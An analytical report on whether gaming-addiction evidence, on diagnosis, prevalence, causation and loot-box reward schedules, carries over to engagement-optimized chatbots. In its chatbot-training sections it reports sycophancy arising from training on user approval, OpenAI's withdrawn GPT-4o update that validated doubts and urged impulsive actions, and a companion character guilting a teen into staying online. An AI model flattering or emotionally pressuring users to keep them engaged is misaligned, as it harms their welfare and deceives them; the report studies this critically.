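# What gaming addiction research reveals about engagement-optimized conversational AI

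## The argument from games to chatbots, and the terms it uses

Gaming addiction research is the study of people who lose control over how much they play video games and keep playing even though it seriously damages their lives. For two decades, psychologists and psychiatrists have asked how many players this affects, whether the games or the players' other problems cause it, and whether some game features do more harm than others. One much-debated feature is the loot box, an item with random contents that players often buy with real money.

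Chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, raise these questions again. Developers sometimes train chatbots on what users approve of, or choose between versions by how much people use them. If certain game features can keep some adolescents playing longer than is good for them, a chatbot developed this way might do the same.

Ethan, aged 17, is a case study in *Lived experiences of gambling in teenage boys and young men*, qualitative research by the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain. He played FIFA, a football game that sells packs of random players. He began opening packs for fun with friends, but once he earned his own money he was spending £100 or more in a single week. A good card felt like a win, and after a bad one he wanted to try again. He quit the game after noticing how angry and deflated it left him. In Gordon and Ash's *What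 do children and young people think about loot boxes?*, another young player said that everything was telling them to stop, but "my brain was like 'keep opening'".

The comparable chatbot accounts come from Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) read 318 posts by users who said they were 13 to 17. One user could not stay off the site for more than an hour and asked other users for tips. Another missed the bot and felt anxious whenever offline, but felt bad while chatting because the characters were fake.

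In both cases, a teenager wants to stop but takes one more turn. The resemblance is suggestive, but neither source can show how common such cases are. Namvarpour and colleagues found posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so most of the posts came from people who were already worried.

### Five premises

The argument from games to chatbots needs five premises:

1. Some game features cause loss of control or harm in some adolescents.
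2. They do so through mechanisms that researchers can identify.
3. Chatbots have those mechanisms, or training on user approval or retention produces them.
4. Users respond to the mechanisms in a chatbot as players do in a game.
5. Restricting the mechanism reduces the harm.

Carry-over means that a mechanism found in games works the same way in chatbots. The argument depends on all five premises being true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about 33 per cent. If any premise is false, chatbots could still harm people in a way that no game does, and the gaming evidence would then be a poor guide to the remedy.

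### Reinforcement, addiction and heavy use

Reinforcement occurs when the consequence of an action makes a person more likely to repeat it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish two forms. In positive reinforcement, the action brings something the person wants, such as a rare player card in a game. In negative reinforcement, it removes something unpleasant, such as when messaging a chatbot relieves loneliness. Both are ordinary parts of learning. Reinforcement also brings people back to a good bakery, so evidence that a chatbot reinforces its own use is far from enough to show that it is addictive.

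A behavioural addiction is a loss of control over a non-drug activity, which the person continues despite serious harm to their life. The amount of use alone does not determine whether someone is addicted. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* (Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the criteria in the main diagnostic manuals centre on loss of control and include significant distress and impaired functioning.

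Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors*, went further and proposed exclusion criteria. According to *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, a behaviour does not qualify if an underlying disorder explains it, the person wilfully chooses it, it is intense but causes no impairment or distress, or it is a way of coping. The last exclusion matters for chatbots because teenagers in 39 of the 318 Character.AI posts described the service as a way to manage stress or escape their problems. On a strict reading, some of the most troubled users would fall outside the definition, even if the habit was harming them badly.

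Symptom lists have the opposite weakness because they can classify too many behaviours as addictions. Many researchers use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, alters mood, requires growing amounts, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and returns after attempts to quit. Namvarpour and colleagues sorted their posts under these headings. But *Does nose spray addiction exist?* found that the same components also fit people who overuse nasal spray. The paper cites a more demanding test for any new addictive behaviour, which requires evidence of real impairment, a good fit with theories of addiction, and evidence that the psychological mechanisms of known addictions are involved. Posts from distressed users can help show impairment, but they are weak evidence about mechanisms.

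This report therefore distinguishes between heavy use, problematic use and gaming disorder. Heavy use means playing for many hours. Problematic use means a high score on a symptom questionnaire. Gaming disorder is a diagnosis in the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the diagnosis requires that impaired control over gaming cause significant impairment in the person's life.

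Ballou and Van Rooij (2021), in *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, show why the first two differ. They gave 424 Dutch and Flemish players several gaming questionnaires and three measures of well-being. In all 972 versions of the analysis, higher symptom scores went with lower well-being, with a median standardised coefficient of −0.39 (a moderate link, where zero means none). Weekly hours added little or nothing, although the players averaged 23 hours a week. Ballou and Van Rooij were also reluctant to infer a clinical disorder from survey answers alone.

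### What different studies can show

Interviews and forum posts show what an experience is like and suggest possible causes, but they cannot establish those causes, even when the people reporting them are confident. Newcastle University's *Gaming loot boxes harm children, says new report* (2022) announced that in-game purchases cause financial and emotional harm. The research behind it followed 42 families in North East England through repeated conversations and recorded play. This is good evidence that children regret purchases and lose track of spending, but the study had no comparison group of similar children without loot boxes, so it cannot establish that the purchases caused the harm.

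In a cross-sectional study, researchers measure many people once and look for things that occur together. Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019), in *Adolescents and loot boxes*, surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18 and found that those with more gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. The link was sizeable, with one statistically accounting for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. Buying loot boxes might lead to problem gambling, people with gambling problems might find loot boxes especially attractive, or a third factor, such as impulsiveness, might produce both.

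Longitudinal studies measure the same people repeatedly, which helps show the order of events. *Problematic gaming in occasional, low, intermediate or heavy use gamers* reanalyzed data on adolescents and found that changes in problematic gaming were associated mainly with changes in playing time among occasional players, and mainly with changes in impulse control among heavy players. Longitudinal studies also show whether a problem lasts. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several activities was often temporary. Even so, something unmeasured, such as a family breakup, can change both a teenager's mood and their gaming.

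Randomised studies deal with that problem by assigning people by chance to a version with the feature or one without it, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. But these studies can miss rare harms. If a feature seriously harmed one adolescent in fifty, a trial with 200 adolescents in each group would include about four people vulnerable to that harm per group, and the average result could look like no effect. Short trials also tend to measure spending or time, whereas addiction takes months to show.

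### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions helpfully. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two steps that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good replies written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely.

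People cannot rate every reply by hand, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. In a common method, raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and developers adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

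Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for A predicts that raters choose it about 88 per cent of the time. The chatbot then learns to write replies that score well. Developers can instead leave the chatbot unchanged, have it write several replies and send the highest-scoring one. Either way, the scores reflect what raters preferred, so if raters tend to prefer flattery, the result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

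The word "reinforcement" refers to two processes here. Training reinforces the chatbot's tendency to write certain replies, and those replies may then reinforce the user's habit of sending messages. The first process is a documented engineering method, but it is an open question whether the second is anything like a loot box.

User data can also influence a chatbot after training. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a chatbot to different groups of users and compares ratings and usage. If the company picks the version that people use more, it is selecting for engagement, even if it trained neither version on usage data.

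### Approval, engagement, retention and welfare

Approval, engagement and retention are different measurements, and none of them measures welfare. The hypothetical case of Dana, a 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every night, shows how much they can differ.

| Quantity | What it is | Dana's first month |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | Stated liking for a reply | Thumbs-up on 27 of 30 rated replies |
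| Engagement | Measured use, such as messages or days active | 150 messages a day, on 29 days |
| Retention | Share of users still active after a set number of days | Counts as retained on day 30 |
| Welfare | How well the user's life is going | Sleeps five hours, has left the school orchestra, has twice failed to cut down |

Dana may have meant every thumbs-up, since each reply was kind or funny. The damage came from the total amount of chatting and from what it displaced, such as the orchestra, and a rating of one reply at one in the morning measures neither. Low numbers also don't mean a product is bad. Someone who asks how to reset a router, gets the answer and never returns is better off but adds almost nothing to the first three rows.

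The commercial measures can also conflict. A clear answer may earn approval but end the conversation, while a character who leaves a story on a cliffhanger may keep a user typing without earning a thumbs-up. Evidence about training on approval therefore does not necessarily apply to training on retention.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in A/B tests seemed to like the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI was judging the model's behaviour and had not measured its effects on users' lives. Still, the episode shows that users can favourably rate a model whose replies its own developer considers bad for people.

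### What would support or defeat each premise

The strongest support for the claim that game features harm some adolescents (premise 1) would come from trials that remove a feature, or from longitudinal studies in which exposure comes before the loss of control. The claim would be weaker if large studies with good measures found no effect even among vulnerable players, or if earlier depression or impulsiveness explained the whole association.

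To identify the mechanism (premise 2), researchers have to separate attractions that games sell together. Gordon and Ash heard many reasons for repeat purchases: a particular item, suspense, friends and streamers who buy, status, an advantage in play, and the chance to resell. A test of unpredictability would compare two versions of a game with the same average payout, one with random rewards and one with fixed rewards. If players lost control equally often in both, unpredictability would not explain the loss of control.

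Whether chatbots contain the mechanism (premise 3) depends partly on their design and partly on their training. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) report that one user's character acts upset when told the user will be away, which puts social pressure on the user to stay. The report does not show where this behaviour came from, because the character's written description or fiction in the model's pretraining data could produce it without any retention target. The best test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the approval or retention signal and compare their replies to the same prompts.

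The answer may also vary by product. A general assistant mostly helps with tasks, a role-play app supplies endless stories, and a companion chatbot is designed to keep up a relationship. Shen and colleagues studied Reddit entries from people describing addictive use and classed 125 as escapist role-play, 86 as attachment to a companion and 13 as compulsive information-seeking. These counts don't measure the risk of each kind of use, because nobody knows how many people use chatbots in each way without trouble. The proportions also depend on which forums the researchers chose. The product types overlap in use as well. OpenAI acknowledges that people now use ChatGPT, a general assistant, for deeply personal advice.

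Premise 4, that users respond as players do, may be the most vulnerable. Shen and colleagues think chatbots draw people in by giving them exactly what they want with minimal effort, an appeal they call the "AI Genie" in their title. A loot box does nearly the opposite, since it mostly withholds what the player wants. If they are right, some chatbot users have a serious problem that unpredictable rewards do not explain. It would help to test this premise with an experiment that varied only how predictable the replies were and tracked both messages sent and attempts to stop.

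Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence for the claim that restriction reduces harm (premise 5). In *A Wise Intervention for Adolescents Who Purchase Loot Boxes (WISEBOx)*, González-Cabrera, Caba-Machado and colleagues (2026) tried a psychological intervention with 38 past buyers and no control group. Fewer reported buying at a follow-up one month later than in the year before the study, but a month gives people much less time to buy anything than a year does. The researchers call for controlled tests. The intervention also targeted the buyers and did not change the loot boxes.

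A convincing test would introduce a restriction for randomly chosen users and measure sleep, schoolwork and distress as well as use of the product. It would also have to track use of similar sites, because some teenagers in the Character.AI posts tried them after unwelcome changes. Finally, it would have to record any benefits that users lost. One user in Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's collection said that the app had helped with managing mental health and that an age restriction had ended their access.

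## Gaming disorder in adolescents and what causes it

To study whether a game feature causes players to lose control, researchers first need a way to distinguish loss of control from enthusiasm. Psychiatry has two definitions of gaming disorder, and some people meet only one of them.

### Two definitions and two players

The ICD-11 diagnosis has three features. The player has impaired control over gaming, including when it starts, how long it lasts and when it ends. Gaming increasingly takes precedence over other interests and daily activities. The player keeps playing, or plays more, despite negative consequences. According to WHO, the pattern would normally have been evident for at least 12 months. CISMeF's *Gaming disorder*, an entry in a French medical catalogue, gives a fuller version of the ICD-11 wording, in which marked distress can replace significant impairment.

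The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, has included "internet gaming disorder" since 2013, but only as a condition for further study. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of the disorder. The DSM-5 definition requires at least five of nine symptoms within 12 months and significant impairment or distress.

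Isla and Marek, two invented 15-year-olds, each play for 25 hours a week.

| DSM-5 symptom | Isla | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with gaming | Plans tactics during lessons | No |
| Withdrawal symptoms | Gets irritable when the internet fails | No |
| Tolerance (needing more and more time) | Needs longer sessions than last year | No |
| Failed attempts to control gaming | No | Keeps resolving to stop at midnight, then plays until four |
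| Loss of interest in earlier hobbies | Gave up the piano | Gave up football |
| Continuing despite known problems | No | Knows that lost sleep is why he is failing maths |
| Deceiving others about the amount | No | Tells his parents he was asleep |
| Playing to escape a bad mood | Plays after a bad day | No |
| Risking or losing a relationship, job or education | No | May have to repeat the school year |

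Isla has five symptoms, but she sleeps well, keeps up with her schoolwork and friends, and stops playing when she means to. She has neither disorder because she has no significant impairment or distress. Marek also has five symptoms, but he has lost control of his gaming, it has displaced the rest of his life, and he keeps playing although he knows the harm it does. He therefore fits both definitions if this pattern has lasted a year.

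A questionnaire that only counted symptoms would give Isla and Marek the same score. Each has five of the nine symptoms, and they share only one, the smallest overlap possible. There are 256 combinations of symptoms that reach the DSM-5 threshold. Nagata and colleagues report this variety as a major criticism of the list, but note that most DSM-5 diagnoses allow it. It is a more serious problem when researchers drop the impairment requirement, because impairment is what separates Isla from Marek.

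### How many adolescents are affected

Nagata and colleagues drew together 51 reviews and concluded that one of the two disorders affects 6 to 10 per cent of adolescents and young adults worldwide. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 6.2 per cent across nine meta-analyses, which also covered adults. Most such figures come from questionnaires, so they measure problematic use more than diagnosed illness.

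Even a good questionnaire can overstate how common a rare condition is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 adolescents really have gaming disorder, and that a questionnaire correctly identifies 90 per cent of them and correctly clears 95 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 18 of the 20, but also 49 of the 980 who don't have the disorder. The estimated prevalence will be 6.7 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and almost three-quarters of the adolescents flagged will not have the disorder.

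Prevalence estimates also depend on who is surveyed. In the meta-analyses that Poon and colleagues compared, the median prevalence was 8.2 per cent among gamers and 3.1 per cent in the general population. One meta-analysis in Nagata and colleagues' overview estimated worldwide prevalence at about 3 per cent, or about 2 per cent when limited to studies with stricter sampling. The lower estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.19 to 17.12 per cent.

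Questionnaires based on the ICD-11 tend to give lower prevalence figures because they focus on the three core features and on impairment. In *Epidemiology of adolescent gaming disorder*, Busch, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) used one in yearly surveys of German families from 2019 to 2024. Adolescents counted as cases only if they passed separate cutoffs for symptoms and negative consequences and reported that the problems had persisted over the year. Prevalence rose from 2.9 per cent in 2019 to 6.5 per cent in 2023, then fell to 3.9 per cent in 2024. The questionnaire stayed the same, so changes in wording cannot explain the rise. Busch and colleagues link the increase to the COVID-19 pandemic, although the peak came late.

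Other researchers doubt that the questionnaires all measure the same thing. In *Measuring Internet Gaming Disorder and Gaming Disorder*, Karhulahti, Martončik and Adamkovič (2021) compared 17 questionnaires with the official criteria and found that all but one omitted part of them. *Ontological diversity in gaming disorder measurement* then compared questionnaires based on different definitions in a nationally representative survey. In *Different ontologies, different constructs*, a recommendation of that study for publication, Pennington (2022) concluded that these questionnaires identify different groups of people.

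Some of those people may not have a problem with video games. Karhulahti and Auranen (2025), in *Systematic Error in Gaming Disorder Measures*, surveyed the Finnish public for people who had sought treatment for gaming. They found 44, of whom seven came forward for the study, and a clinician's interviews showed that six of the seven had sought help for gambling. Seven people are far too few to estimate how common the mistake is. Karhulahti and Auranen also checked the validated English questionnaires and found none with an instruction to leave gambling out, even though many gambling products are also digital games. This omission could inflate prevalence estimates and create part of the statistical link between problem gaming and problem gambling.

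A few per cent of adolescents probably have a serious problem with gaming. Whether a study's estimate is closer to 2 or 10 per cent depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how.

### A disorder, a way of coping, or a label

Some researchers question the diagnosis. One objection is that some adolescents game heavily to cope with depression, loneliness or trouble at home, so a separate diagnosis mistakes a response to these problems for a disorder. Playing to escape bad moods is also a poor sign of the disorder, since Nagata and colleagues cite evidence that gamers without it do so too.

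Nagata and colleagues reply that psychiatric conditions commonly occur together, and that a harmful way of coping can develop into a disorder. The reply is persuasive up to a point. If Marek began playing to forget his parents' divorce, he may still be unable to stop two years later, when the divorce no longer troubles him. But the reply does not show how often this happens, and an adolescent whose gaming fades once their depression lifts probably never needed a second diagnosis.

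Evidence on how long gaming disorder lasts gives the sceptics some support. In Busch and colleagues' surveys, only 23 to 36 per cent of the adolescents who met the criteria in one year met them again in the next. Some of that change must be noise, because someone just above a cutoff can fall below it by answering one question differently. But even with a generous allowance for noise, gaming disorder in adolescence often seems to pass. It was more likely to last in adolescents who had higher stress and spent longer gaming.

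Among treatments for gaming disorder, Nagata and colleagues found the strongest evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change habits of thought and behaviour. The same kind of therapy also treats depression and anxiety, so when gaming symptoms improve, it is unclear whether gaming was the underlying problem. Many of the treatment studies also had short follow-ups or no control group.

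Another objection is that the diagnosis spreads moral panic and makes ordinary enthusiasts look ill. Defenders answer that the impairment requirement exists to protect people like Isla, and that talk of panic belittles people with severe problems. This is a good defence of the diagnosis in a clinic, where someone can ask Isla about school and sleep, but it is less convincing for a headline prevalence figure based on a symptom count, where nobody asked respondents about impairment.

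The argument from games to chatbots can hold whether or not gaming disorder is really a form of coping. If it is, a game's design could still turn a temporary comfort into a habit that the adolescent cannot break. Premise 1 depends more on whether gaming itself causes any of the harm.

### Mental health problems before gaming problems

Falcione and Weber (2025), in *Psychopathology and Gaming Disorder in Adolescents*, tested whether psychopathology or gaming disorder comes first. They used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, in which researchers assess a large US cohort every year. Their sample was 4,289 adolescents who had played video games at some point during three waves, at ages 11–12, 12–13 and 13–14.

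The adolescents answered six questions about gaming, which covered thinking about games, needing to play more, playing to forget problems, failing to cut down, getting upset when unable to play, and harm to schoolwork. Each answer scored from 1 to 6, so totals could range from 6 to 36, and the average totals fell between 10 and 12. Parents rated their children's depression, anxiety, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), social problems and conduct disorder. Falcione and Weber combined these ratings into a single measure of mental health problems.

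Their main analysis was a cross-lagged panel model, which uses each measure in one year to predict both measures in the next. In simplified form, with $G$ for gaming symptoms and $P$ for mental health problems:

$$G_{t+1} = aG_t + bP_t + \text{error}$$

$$P_{t+1} = cP_t + dG_t + \text{error}$$

The terms $a$ and $c$ account for the tendency of both kinds of problem to persist. A positive $b$ means adolescents with more mental health problems this year tend to have more gaming symptoms next year than their current gaming would predict. A positive $d$ means gaming also predicts later mental health problems, beyond what current mental health would predict.

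Falcione and Weber found evidence that mental health problems predict later gaming symptoms ($b$). When they adjusted only for sex, $b$ was 0.03 from the first wave to the second and 0.07 from the second to the third. When they also adjusted for impulsivity, bullying, family conflict and bad life events, $b$ fell to 0.01 in the first interval, which was indistinguishable from zero, and to 0.04 in the second, with a confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.07. Gaming symptoms did not significantly predict later mental health problems ($d$) in either interval.

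Analysed separately, depression, anxiety and social problems at the second wave each predicted gaming symptoms at the third, with coefficients of 0.04 or 0.05. ADHD predicted gaming symptoms only from the first wave to the second, and conduct disorder did not predict them.

These effects are small. A coefficient of 0.04 means that an adolescent one standard deviation higher in mental health problems would score about a quarter of a point higher a year later on the gaming scale, which has a 30-point range. Falcione and Weber reply that cross-lagged effects are usually small, and that theirs fall at the 31st and 51st percentiles of those in related fields. This defence is reasonable, but an effect of typical size can still be too small for a parent or doctor to learn much from it about one child.

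The outcome was also a symptom score, not a diagnosis. By a suggested cutoff on the same scale, 28 per cent of the sample were at high risk of gaming disorder in the last wave, several times the German figures. It is hard to believe that more than a quarter of American 13-year-olds who play games are close to a clinical disorder.

### What the design cannot exclude

Hamm (2025) reported the results for the researchers' university in *Video game addiction in teens likely stems from preexisting mental health issues*. Falcione told Hamm that gaming had become an "unhealthy coping mechanism" for the affected adolescents. Weber was more cautious, saying the study could not fully rule out a downward spiral in which gaming addiction and mental health issues make each other worse.

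That caution is justified because the model compares adolescents with one another to see whether those with more problems than their peers later rank higher on gaming. But a downward spiral happens within one person, who feels worse after a bad month of gaming and then plays more. Yearly measurements could also easily miss a spiral that lasted only a few weeks.

Only parents rated the adolescents' mental health, and parents tend to underestimate adolescents' symptoms. If gaming made a boy miserable and he hid it from his mother, her ratings would miss the effect. The sample also stopped at 14, before many adolescents have their own money or control over their bedtime.

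The data did not include which games the adolescents played, and this is the study's most important gap for the argument about design. The study shows that vulnerability matters, but it did not measure rewards or any other game feature, so it cannot show that these matter less than depression. Hamm's article nevertheless presents the results as pointing to players' existing problems rather than to the addictive rewards and punishments of games.

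### Gaming problems before mental health problems

Other longitudinal studies have found the effect that Falcione and Weber did not, including one that used the same cohort and gaming questionnaire. In *Situating problematic gaming and psychotic-like experiences in the adolescent landscape of affordances*, Paquin, Lavallee and colleagues (2026) followed 6,467 gamers from age 12 to 13. Adolescents with more gaming symptoms at 12 reported more distress from psychotic-like experiences at 13, even after the researchers adjusted for such experiences at 12. Psychotic-like experiences are unusual thoughts and perceptions, such as feeling persecuted or hearing strange sounds, that resemble symptoms of psychosis but are less intense.

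The coefficient was 0.13 for each point on the gaming scale, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.17. It can't be compared with Falcione and Weber's because Paquin and colleagues put distress on a logarithmic scale and multiplied it by ten. Most participants had low scores on both measures, and few would have been close to having a psychotic disorder.

The two results can both be right. Psychotic-like experiences were not among the five problems that parents rated, and a child may tell a researcher about hearing strange sounds but not mention them at home. The link in Paquin and colleagues' study may also reflect how children answer questionnaires, because the same child answered both and a child who readily reports one kind of trouble may readily report another. Their main model did not adjust for depression, impulsivity or bullying, any of which could lead to both problematic gaming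 and psychotic-like experiences. They acknowledge that unmeasured influences could account for the link. If problematic gaming does cause these experiences, they suspect it does so partly by isolating adolescents and causing conflict with other people.

In *Association Between Problematic Online Gaming and Subsequent Psychotic Experiences in Adolescents*, Narita, Yamasaki and colleagues (2024) followed 1,722 adolescents in Tokyo who had no psychotic experiences at 14 and looked for new ones at 16. Starting with unaffected people makes it less likely that the experiences came before the gaming problem. Only 55 had psychotic experiences at 16, so a few cases could change the estimate.

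*Problematic online gaming mediates the association between attention-deficit/hyperactivity and subsequent mental health* measured ADHD symptoms at age 12, problematic online gaming at 14 and mental health at 16 in 3,171 adolescents. After adjustment, a high degree of problematic gaming was associated with a 62 per cent higher risk of new depression, or 7.8 extra cases per 100 adolescents, which implies a risk of roughly 20 in 100 rather than 13. The risk of new anxiety was about twice as high, and the risk of new psychotic experiences was 72 per cent higher.

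These effects are much larger than a quarter of a point on a symptom scale, and they run from gaming to mental health. The researchers used a doubly robust method, which combines a model of who develops problematic gaming with a model of who later becomes unwell. The estimate is valid if either model is right, but only if the researchers measured everything important that influences both gaming and mental health, which nobody can verify from the data.

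The Tokyo analysis also suggests that an existing vulnerability could lead to problematic gaming, which could in turn contribute to depression. Adolescents with more ADHD symptoms at 12 had more problematic gaming at 14, and gaming accounted for about 29 per cent of the link between ADHD symptoms and later depressive symptoms. In *ADHD and gaming addiction in adolescents*, Lopez, Lopez-Flores and colleagues (2026) also found a link between ADHD and gaming in the US cohort, where children with ADHD scored 1.3 points higher on the six-question gaming scale.

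In slightly older people, ADHD and gaming disorder appear to influence each other with similar strength. *Bidirectional Associations Between Self-Reported Gaming Disorder and Adult Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* followed young Swiss men from age 20 to 25. ADHD at 20 raised the odds of gaming disorder at 25 by a factor of about 1.7, and gaming disorder at 20 raised the odds of ADHD at 25 by a factor of about 1.5.

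Frequent gaming alone looks much less dangerous. McGill University's *Study finds weak link between adolescent media use and psychotic experiences* describes earlier research, also led by Paquin, on 1,226 people. Frequent gaming in adolescence was only weakly associated with psychotic experiences in adulthood, and childhood mental health and interpersonal difficulties largely explained the association. Isla's 25 hours a week therefore give little reason to worry, but Marek's failed attempts to stop may be an early sign of more serious problems.

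Across these studies, the evidence that existing problems lead to problematic gaming is more consistent than the evidence for the reverse. But one null result based on yearly parent ratings is not enough to dismiss the reverse effect, especially when the Tokyo estimates are so large. Modest effects in both directions, with troubled adolescents drawn to games and some of them ending up worse off, fit the findings better than an effect in only one direction.

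### Which features might matter

None of these studies shows which features of a game could drive such a loop. *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, a 2023 review by Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues, sorts candidate features by the kind of learning they might exploit.

In model-free learning, a person's past rewards give an action a stored value, and the person repeats it without much thought about the consequences. Marek sees the game's logo and starts a match before he has decided to play. In model-based learning, a person imagines what each choice will lead to and picks the one that seems best. Marek considers going to bed but thinks he is one match away from the next rank, and decides the rank is worth more than the sleep. Most behaviour mixes the two, and either can go wrong. Failures of model-based learning are easy to overlook,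 but a person can repeatedly choose a harmful activity because it looks like the best option at the time.

| Type of learning | What the feature does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Rewards actions unpredictably | Loot boxes, randomly generated content |
| Model-free | Triggers a learned response with personalised cues | Push notifications in gambling and social media apps |
| Model-based | Makes the activity seem more valuable | Role-playing, realistic graphics, achievements |
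| Model-based | Interferes with deliberation | Countdown offers, autoplay on streaming services |
| Model-based | Satisfies a goal only partly | A completed level that opens another |
| Model-based | Encourages distorted beliefs | A game world that carries on while the player is away |

Flayelle and colleagues conclude from the gaming research that more complex, endless and socially driven games are associated with higher rates of problem gaming. An endless game gives the player no natural place to stop, because each goal leads to another. In a social game, leaving also means missing what friends are doing. Massively multiplayer online games combine both qualities in a shared world that never closes, and their players tend to report more symptoms than players of other games.

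The same players also score higher on depression, social anxiety and novelty-seeking, and lower on self-esteem. The games may harm them, or vulnerable people may be more likely to choose these games. Comparing games by their rates of problem play can therefore mislead. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 12 per cent of depressed players and 4 per cent of other players develop a problem, whatever they play. If 40 per cent of an online world's players are depressed, its overall rate will be 7.2 per cent. If only 10 per cent of a puzzle game's players are depressed, its rate will be 4.8 per cent. The online world will look 50 per cent more dangerous, even though the difference comes entirely from who plays it.

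Flayelle and colleagues warn that most research on game design is cross-sectional, so it cannot show how gaming problems develop or whether any particular feature helps to start them or make them worse. Their taxonomy is a set of reasoned hypotheses. It explains how each feature could undermine control but provides no evidence that any of them do.

Game companies are in a better position to find out what causes gaming disorder, but they usually measure use and spending instead. According to Flayelle and colleagues, companies can release features widely, keep those that increase use or spending, and drop the rest without knowing why any of them work. Their records might show that a feature makes people play longer, but outside researchers rarely see those records, and longer play is not the same as loss of control.

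### Why design and vulnerability can interact

Premise 1 is that some game features cause loss of control or harm in some adolescents. The longitudinal studies support part of this, since problematic gaming may well worsen some adolescents' mental health, but they do not show that a particular feature made the gaming problematic. The premise is probably true of at least some features, though that judgement rests more on theory than on direct tests.

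Prior vulnerability is weaker evidence against game design as a cause of gaming disorder than it may seem. Even if depressed adolescents are more prone to problematic gaming, that doesn't explain why they lose control over games and not over playing the guitar. Flayelle and colleagues suggest several ways in which a game's features could affect vulnerable people most. Absorbing graphics and stories give almost anyone pleasure, which is positive reinforcement, but they also relieve distress, which is negative reinforcement. Ranks and teammates' praise matter more to a teenager who gets little recognition at school. An offer with a countdown is harder to resist for someone who already struggles to consider later consequences.

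An interaction of this kind would make the effect of design easy to miss. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adolescents, 100 are depressed. Without a certain feature, 5 per cent of the depressed adolescents and 1 per cent of the others would develop a gaming problem, 14 cases in total. The feature raises the rate among the depressed adolescents to 15 per cent and has no effect on the others, which brings the total to 24. If every popular game had the feature, a study like Falcione and Weber's would find that depression strongly predicted gaming problems but could not detect the feature's role. Removing the feature would still prevent 10 of the 24 cases, all among the depressed adolescents.

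## Variable rewards and the evidence from loot boxes

Loot boxes offer one of the best chances to trace harm to a single game feature. They give rewards unpredictably, a pattern psychologists have studied in animals and gamblers since the 1950s. Several research teams have also followed young buyers to see whether they later develop problems.

### Reinforcement schedules

A reinforcement schedule is a rule that determines which actions earn a reward. The table shows how three schedules would work in a game where players open chests to look for gold.

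| Schedule | Rule | Usual pace | When the gold runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Every chest contains gold | Steady until the player has enough | Player soon stops |
| Fixed-ratio | Every tenth chest contains gold | Fast, with a pause after each reward | Player carries on for longer |
| Variable-ratio | Gold comes after an unpredictable number of chests, ten on average | Fast and steady, with little pause | Player often carries on longest |

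Extinction, the fading of a habit after its rewards stop, is slower after partial reinforcement, where only some actions earn a reward. A player who has found gold in every chest has reason to stop after one or two empty ones, but someone who has found it in one chest out of ten is used to long empty runs and will take much longer to notice that the gold is gone.

Slow extinction alone does not show that unpredictability matters, because a fixed-ratio schedule is also a form of partial reinforcement. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) reviews the few direct comparisons of fixed and unpredictable ratios. One animal experiment found no difference between them, but more recent work found more persistence with unpredictable ratios, particularly when rewards were very rare.

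James and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 122 people played a simulated slot machine. It paid out on either 30 or 70 per cent of gambles, with a wait of 3 or 10 seconds between rounds. Once players had won £10, the machine paid nothing for the next 50 rounds, without warning. Players from the 30 per cent machine kept gambling longer, especially if they were used to the 10-second wait.

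That result fits the theory, but it has other possible explanations. A rough calculation from the stakes and prizes suggests that players on the 30 per cent machine needed more than three times as many gambles to reach £10, so they also had more practice. Eighteen people dropped out, mostly from the group with rare wins and long waits, which may have left it with unusually patient players. Both machines were unpredictable, so the experiment tested the effect of how often rewards came rather than whether players could predict them.

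### What a 10 per cent chance means

Suppose that a loot box costs £2 and has a 10 per cent chance of containing the one card a player wants. The average number of boxes needed is 1/0.1 = 10, at a cost of £20. But the chance of still having nothing after $n$ boxes is

$$0.9^n$$

so 35 per cent of players have nothing after 10 boxes and 12 per cent have nothing after 20. About half get the card within seven boxes, while roughly one in eight spends £40 without getting it.

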